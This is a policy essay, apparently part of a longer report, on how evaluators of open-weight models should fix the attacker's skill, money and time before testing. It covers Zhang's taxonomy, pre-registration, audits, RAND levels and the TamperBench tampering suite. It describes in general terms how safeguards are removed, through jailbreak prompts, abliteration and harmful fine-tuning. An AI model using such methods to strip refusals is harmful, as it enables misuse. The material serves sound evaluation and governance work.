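The age of the model matters as well. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the laboratory trial's chat transcripts and notebooks. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right materials for a cloning task, but the notebooks showed that only 29 had used both the right DNA fragments and the right method in their final attempt. Twelve people succeeded, which is 21 percent of 56 but 41 percent of 29. Some failures that looked like poor lab technique may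 therefore have come from the models' bad advice, including mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. Hong and colleagues had warned against treating their result as an estimate of worst-case risk.

### How much freedom developers should have

There are decent reasons for flexible wording, even though the invented example makes it look like a loophole. No single description of skill and money suits both a hacker and a poisoner, since a tester might reasonably allow the hacker a hundred tries at a private copy of a program and the poisoner only one. As AISI notes, falling token prices also put large budgets within reach of more people, so a dollar figure in a statute would describe a stronger attacker every year. A detailed description might also help attackers, for example by revealing which training data made a model most dangerous.

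The first argument against latitude in specifying the attacker is that it makes test results hard to compare. Gupta and colleagues complain that existing weapons evaluations define non-experts, baselines and scoring so differently that readers can hardly compare their results. If one developer reports a score of 38 and another reports 52, a reader can't tell whether the second model is more dangerous or its testers spent more.

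Zhang's objection to unchecked promises of "realistic" testing applies here too, since 38 is realistic for a hobbyist and 52 for a well-funded group.

The developer's incentives are the more serious problem. A company that wants to publish can run the cheap attack, truthfully report its score of 38, and call that attacker relevant. If it has run both attacks, it can decide which attacker is relevant after seeing the scores. Proposals to fix the attacker in advance are meant to prevent this. Even a team acting in good faith will find the hobbyist more plausible if it has a launch date and a limited budget.

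The first two arguments for latitude justify flexible wording only in the general rule. The drafters of a law or a company framework can't anticipate every scenario or next year's prices, so "relevant misuse actors" is a sensible phrase there. The people testing a particular model know which harm they are studying and can look up current computing prices, so they have no such excuse for leaving the attacker's budget, time or number of attempts unspecified.

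Concern about helping attackers justifies only keeping a sensitive description of the attacker confidential. A developer can still write the description down, test against it, and show it to a regulator or an outside evaluator without publishing it. Zhang accepts that secrecy about test methods may keep dangerous information from spreading, but notes that it also makes the tests harder to verify and compare.

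The baseline may be the hardest result to publish. If the developer in the example announced that $1 million of training raises the older model's score from 29 to 50, it would tell criminals that the training is worth paying for on a model they can already download. That is a good reason to withhold the score from the public, but not from the regulator.

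## Proposals to fix attacker profiles before testing

Medical researchers often register a trial's planned analysis before they see any results, so that they can't later pick the measure that makes the treatment look best. Economists keep a similar registry for randomised trials. Before anyone knows how a model scores, an AI developer could likewise register the skill, money and time of the attacker it will simulate. A company that had registered a group with $1 million to spend could not switch to a hobbyist after seeing that the model scored low enough for release only when the attacker was a hobbyist.

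Zhang developed this idea in his master's project at Tsinghua University, the same paper that surveyed company frameworks. He proposes a shared set of categories for describing attackers, with audits to check that developers use them. Developers could still disagree about which attacker is most worrying, but they would describe their attackers in the same terms, so readers could see where two tests differ. As a warning, he cites a study of six agencies that rate companies' environmental and social records. Their ratings correlated at only 0.38 to 0.71, partly because the agencies rated different attributes.

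### Six attributes and 29 tiers

Five of the attributes have five tiers each, and infrastructure has four.

| Attribute | Tiers, from weakest to strongest |
|---|---|
| Technical sophistication (S) | S1 prompts a model through existing interfaces; S2 runs a private copy; S3 builds tools and workflows around it; S4 changes the weights; S5 achieves what the field thought impossible |
| Prior domain knowledge (P) | P1 none; P2 knows the concepts and can follow protocols; P3 can plan an approach; P4 can carry it out and fix problems alone; P5 has mastered the field |
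| Organisational capacity (C) | C1 one to four people; C2 about 4–12 with an informal leader; C3 12–30 with set roles; C4 30–100 under central command; C5 100 or more with lasting institutional knowledge |
| Operational infrastructure (I) | I1 public resources; I2 restricted resources, such as a university laboratory; I3 the attacker's own purpose-built facilities; I4 large-scale facilities |
| Financial capacity (F) | F1 under $1,000; F2 up to $50,000; F3 up to $1 million; F4 up to $10 million; F5 more |
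| Time horizon (T) | T1 under a day; T2 up to a week; T3 up to a month; T4 up to six months; T5 longer |

A profile lists one tier from each row as a vector, such as [S2, P3, C1, I2, F1, T4]. A developer that is unsure can give a range. For example, T1–T3 means any attacker who takes up to a month.

The evidence for the money tiers comes mainly from a study of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000 in 2026 dollars. For the higher tiers, Zhang uses single cases, including the September 11 attacks, which cost about $900,000, and the sarin programme of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which cost about $69 million. He checked the tier boundaries against current prices for computing, hacking tools and laboratory equipment, and calls the top tier preliminary.

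These figures are better than guesses, but they mostly show what terrorists spent on attacks they already knew how to carry out, such as bombings. The sarin programme cost about 77 times as much as the September 11 attacks. A developer that used the forty plots to set the budget of a biological or chemical attacker could simulate one with far too little money.

To estimate an attacker's time, Zhang uses 272 American terrorism cases with usable dates. A quarter of the attackers planned for 20 days or less, half for up to 95 days, and three quarters for up to 285 days. (He gives the middle half as 20 to 95 days, but his quartiles put it at 20 to 285.) For cyberattacks, he uses the time between a break-in and its discovery, which had a median of 14 days in 2025. That figure partly depends on how quickly defenders notice a break-in, so it is weak evidence of how long a hacker would be willing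 to work. He accepts that the two datasets cover different phases of an attack and treats both as rough guides.

### From a profile to a test

Zhang gives the example of a radicalised graduate researcher, written as the vector [S2, P3, C1, I2, F1, T4]. The researcher has trained in microbiology, works alone, can use a shared university laboratory, has less than $1,000 and has been pursuing the plan for several months. Quizzing the model on biology would show little about how much it helps someone who already knows the subject. Zhang suggests testing whether the model helps with planning and practical obstacles, using participants with doctorates instead of second-year undergraduates.

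Zhang also ties the elicitation method to the attacker's technical tier. Testers might try jailbreak prompts for S1, while for S4 they could fine-tune the model, search systematically for better prompts and add supporting software. He recommends registering this choice in advance. The attacker's other attributes affect the test too. If the attacker could complete some steps alone, testers can supply those steps, so that the model doesn't fail at something the attacker needs no help with. A test that simulates an organised group should run over several sessions and divide the work among participants.

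The link between skill and method needs a correction for open weights. A literal reading would have testers leave the refusals in place for the graduate researcher, who can't retrain a model. But the researcher can download a model from which a stranger has already removed the refusals. A higher tier for organisational capacity wouldn't solve this, because the stranger isn't part of the attacker's organisation. Developers could instead register two vectors, one for the person who modifies the model and one for the end user. The six attributes work for both, although each of Zhang's examples describes a single actor.

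### Where the coding goes wrong

Tier S4 is too broad to be much use for open weights. It covers anyone who changes the weights by fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, pre-training or "abliteration", which removes the internal signal that makes a model refuse. Someone can remove refusals with an automated tool in an afternoon, while pre-training a frontier model takes a large team and, by Zhang's own estimate, more than $10 million.

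The money tiers partly separate these two attackers, since one might be [S4, F1] and the other [S4, F5]. But the S tiers are roughly cumulative, so a person who runs somebody else's program to remove a model's safeguards would rank above an S3 engineer who builds complex automated systems. Zhang designed the table so that others could add tiers, and S4 would be a good one to split first. One tier could cover running a published tool, the next fine-tuning on data the attacker collected, and another large-scale reinforcement learning or pre-training.

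His own examples also show how easily coders can make mistakes. He describes a criminal group of five as having "intermediate technical fluency with AI systems" but codes it S3, although he labels S2 "Intermediate". The group rents its infrastructure, yet he gives it I3, the tier for attackers who own and control theirs. The graduate researcher has little experience beyond consumer chatbots, which sounds like S1, but gets S2. That difference matters because an attacker at S2 can run a private copy of the model that no company can monitor.

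Zhang checked the taxonomy against thirteen published conditions for a good classification, such as categories that don't overlap. None of the conditions requires several people to classify the same attacker separately and compare their answers. Somebody should run that test before an auditor relies on the tiers.

OpenAI's adversary for gpt-oss is a useful trial, because Wallace and colleagues describe it more fully than most developers describe theirs.

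| Attribute | Coding of the gpt-oss adversary |
|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | S4, but without the ability to pre-train a comparable model |
| Prior domain knowledge | Not stated; the ability to collect specialist data suggests P3 or higher |
| Organisational capacity | Blank |
| Operational infrastructure | I2 or I3, depending on whether the adversary borrows or owns the training infrastructure |
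| Financial capacity | F4, for computing alone |
| Time horizon | Blank |

Only the money tier is clear, and that match is partly circular because Zhang used this study as one of his examples for F4. Two attributes are blank, so the adversary could be two engineers working for a month or thirty working for a year.

Another reason domain knowledge is hard to code is that a capable model could supply some of the knowledge that the P tiers are meant to measure. Wallace and colleagues built part of their training data by having the model o3 insert errors into laboratory protocols from the internet, and an attacker could do something similar. The coding also covers only the modifier. The end user in OpenAI's biology scenario is a novice with a basic technical background, perhaps P2, and would need a separate vector.

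Filling in the table takes a few minutes and shows readers what to ask OpenAI, which is a good reason to use the taxonomy even if nobody adopts the rest of the proposal.

### Audits and a public registry

Under Zhang's institutional scheme, a developer would describe its attackers in its frontier safety framework, using all six attributes. With each new model, it would explain in the model card how its tests dealt with them. An independent body would then audit both documents.

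Zhang models the audits on ISO 9001, an international standard for quality management. ISO 9001 auditors first review a company's documents and then check whether the company works as the documents describe. They follow a three-year cycle, whereas Zhang's auditors would return whenever a developer changed its attacker profiles or released a frontier model. The auditing body would also keep a public registry, with sensitive details removed, and date each profile before the test results were known. Readers could see which tiers developers had tested and where the gaps were.

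The auditors would check that a developer had covered every attribute and followed its own description, but not whether the attacker was strong enough. A developer could therefore register a hobbyist as its attacker, test against one and pass. Registration would stop developers from changing the attacker after seeing the score. It would still allow a weak choice at the outset, though that choice would be public.

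The comparison with medicine is also imperfect, because a drug company can't know how a trial will turn out before it has treated any patients, while an AI developer can quickly run a hazard test and then register an attacker profile that suits the results. An earlier registration deadline would help. NIST's draft guidelines already recommend that developers write threat profiles before they train a model, when there is nothing yet to test. Auditors could also check the developer's records for tests run before registration.

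Another weakness is that an audit starting with the model card could begin after the weights are public, because developers usually publish the card on the day they release the model. For open weights, the auditors would have to see a draft of the card and finish the audit before release.

### RAND's levels for weight theft

Companies that protect unreleased weights already have a fixed set of attackers to plan for. RAND defines five levels of attacker, which it calls operational capacity categories. The first four are amateurs; individual professionals; crime syndicates and insiders; and routine operations by leading state agencies. At the fifth level, about 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art spend years and up to $1 billion on a single operation.

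RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 ways to steal weights, and estimated how feasible each was for attackers at each level. A company can therefore choose a level and look up which attacks it needs to stop. For example, eight of the 38 are probably infeasible for attackers at the first three levels but feasible for those at the fourth or fifth. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* applies the same five levels to the theft of research ideas and methods. It describes the protection a company would probably need against a given attacker but does not prescribe which attacker to choose.

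Testers of open weights could adopt RAND's rule that the written definition of each level overrides its title, which is only an example. This would stop a company from calling an attacker a novice without defining the term. RAND also notes that attackers who already have the tools spend much less on each operation than they would if they started from nothing. The same is true of someone modifying a model who already has a working training system, so a budget means little unless the profile also lists what the attacker owns.

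RAND uses a single scale, on which each level includes all the abilities of the levels below it. This is a tolerable simplification for hackers, but it doesn't carry over to modifiers and end users, who may have plenty of knowledge and no money, or the reverse. Zhang's vectors handle this better because each attribute can vary separately.

The number of attackers also matters more for open weights. RAND estimates the chance that one operation succeeds and notes that many attempts would raise the combined chance. Once the weights are public, thousands of people can try to modify them, and end users can download the most successful result anyone shares. A profile of a single typical modifier would not account for the number of attempts or the sharing of results.

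### Tiers of access

Özcan and colleagues propose fixed tiers of access rather than of attackers. Most models could remain fully open. If a model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, the developer could let only verified researchers download it, much as UK Biobank does with health data. The developer could also offer a sandbox where people could use the model but not download the weights. A model too dangerous for any of these options would stay unreleased.

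The relevant attacker depends on the tier of access. A sandbox largely prevents attackers from modifying the model, unless its operator allows fine-tuning. If verified researchers can download the weights, a dishonest researcher remains a threat. Theft also becomes a threat again, since a thief could now steal the weights from any approved university as well as from the developer, and one leak could turn the restricted release into an open one.

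Casper and colleagues discuss a halfway stage in which users run part of the model themselves and the developer keeps the rest on its own servers. Researchers still know little about how easily an attacker could reconstruct the missing part.

Tiered access still requires attacker profiles, because someone has to decide which test results put a model in which tier. Özcan and colleagues want government AI safety institutes to lead on risk thresholds and testing methods, with help from specialists in fields such as chemical weapons. With agreed profiles, developers could match access tiers to attacker tiers. If a model stayed below the limit for a hobbyist but exceeded it for a well-funded group, the developer might release it to verified researchers first instead of having to choose between publishing it and withholding it.

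### Standard suites of tampering attacks

Testers can also fix the set of attacks without describing the attacker. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) assembled nine ways of altering a model, from harmless fine-tuning that weakens safeguards by accident to training on openly harmful data, and applied them all to 21 open-weight models with up to eight billion parameters.

For each combination of model and attack, the researchers tried 40 sets of training settings. They kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge and reasoning test by no more than 10 percent. Without that limit, they could have selected an attack that ruined the model's general abilities. When they maximised harmfulness alone, one model's general score fell from 59 to 18 percent, and a model in that state would be of little use to a criminal.

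Harmfulness scores ranged from 0 to 1, according to how fully and convincingly a model answered dangerous requests. The most effective attack raised every model's score above 0.74, including five whose makers had added special defences. A smaller trial on a model with 70 billion parameters reached 0.93 with only 64 training examples.

Developers who run a shared suite carry out the same attacks, so their results are much easier to compare. A suite works best for testing whether refusals can be removed, because the methods are public and cheap enough for almost any modifier. Hossain and colleagues did not test whether an attacker could add new skills in virology or hacking. A suite also cannot show who would be able to carry out a given attack. A hobbyist might try three sets of training settings rather than 40, and a criminal group might have better data than the suite contains. A registered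 profile could specify the number of trials and the kind of data for each run.

Casper and colleagues also find that no existing toolkit covers the full range of ways to alter a model, such as merging it with another model or compressing it. Researchers measure the effort behind an attack in different units, including tokens, training steps and computing power, so a standards body would have to choose among them before it could set a limit.

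### Who would fix the attacker

General cybersecurity frameworks increasingly let each organisation set its own requirements. RAND warns that organisations can then reach "wildly different conceptions" of what robust security takes. It considers this reasonable when a company mainly risks its own money, but a problem when a failure would harm society. Stricter standards, however, can draw attention away from an organisation's particular needs. Open weights belong with the cases that affect society, because the developer bears little of the harm from misuse.

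A developer that writes its own profile can act quickly and knows its model best, but only its public promise holds it to that profile. A standards body could make profiles comparable across companies. Özcan and colleagues would ideally use international standards such as those of ISO, but consider the process too slow for AI. They prefer to start with the safety institutes, which could work with intelligence and biosecurity agencies and turn secret findings into public guidance. A regulator such as the EU's AI Office could go further and specify which misuse actors it considers relevant. Developers would take that seriously because the office can fine them.

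In a study of security rules in the nuclear, chemical and health care sectors, RAND identifies four foundations of an effective regime: capable institutions, clear requirements, verification and enforcement. Zhang's scheme has requirements and verification, but he describes no penalty for a developer that fails its audit, and without one the main consequence of failing would be embarrassment.

Some company and official documents already specify a fixed attacker for theft. Google's framework refers to RAND's security levels, and the EU Code specifies the thief's team size, time period and budget. For misuse, NIST's threat profiles partly specify the attacker, but they are voluntary and contain no figures. OpenAI told METR that it had registered its biology thresholds internally in advance, which fixes the passing score but not the attacker.

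The most workable arrangement is probably to divide the work between a safety institute, developers and the regulator. Zhang's table allows 12,500 combinations of tiers, far more than anyone could test. The safety institute could choose four or five as reference profiles, each with a modifier and an end user. Developers would test against all of these profiles and add others where a model had unusual abilities. The regulator would decide which results should block a release.

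### Tiers that go out of date

As computing gets cheaper, attacks move into lower cost tiers. If the cost of an attack halves every year, one that costs $200,000 today will cost $25,000 in three years and move from F3 to F2. Attacks also shift between skill tiers, as they did when automated tools for removing refusals appeared.

Zhang left out ISO 9001's regular renewal because he expected audits after each policy change and release to make it unnecessary. Those audits could miss changes outside the company. For example, attacks on a developer's last open model might become much cheaper during two years in which it releases nothing. The auditing body could catch such changes by reviewing the tiers on a fixed date each year, and it could record which version of the tiers each test used. RAND expects that it will need to adjust its own security benchmarks over time.

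Revising an attacker profile is too late once the weights are public, so developers of open models also need to account for future attackers. If costs halve every year, an attacker with $50,000 two years from now will be able to do what costs $200,000 today. The developer could register that future attacker's profile and spend $200,000 on the test before release.

### Training to the test

Developers who know which attacker they will face can build safeguards that stop only that attacker. Hossain and colleagues tuned two defences against a deliberately weak attack, with at most 64 training steps and data that was only 2 percent harmful. In the best case, one defence reduced a model's harmfulness score under that attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Under the full-strength attack, every model defended in this way still scored at least 0.82. A developer that had registered the weak attacker could therefore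 truthfully report a score of 0.07 for a model that was still vulnerable to the stronger attack.

The remedy is to publish the attacker's resources but not the exact attack. An auditor could then choose the method and data within the registered budget shortly before the test. The developer should also report a result for the next attacker tier up. If the score jumps from 0.07 to 0.82, readers will know that the safeguard offers little protection against a slightly better-equipped attacker.

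### When the strongest tier rules out every release

The top tiers together describe an organisation of 100 or more people with over $10 million, large facilities and more than six months to work. No known safeguard would stop such an attacker. If every open release had to be safe from one, developers could publish hardly any capable models.

For many releases, marginal risk is a good reason not to base the outcome on this attacker. Wallace and colleagues assumed an adversary who could not build a comparable model from scratch, and a standards body could write the same limit into its reference profiles. But it should not keep adjusting the profiles until every model passes. Özcan and colleagues ask whether some future models will be too capable for any safe tier of openness, and argue that a developer must not release a model it can't release safely. The tiers are meant to identify such models,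 including any that three people with $5,000 can push over the limit.

Reporting results at several tiers would show where a model exceeds the risk threshold, which is much more informative than a single pass or fail. But if the developer chooses which tier counts after seeing the scores, this brings back the problem that registration was meant to solve. The registered plan therefore has to name the tier that will decide the release. If the plan gives a range, such as F2–F4, the developer should have to pass at the highest tier.
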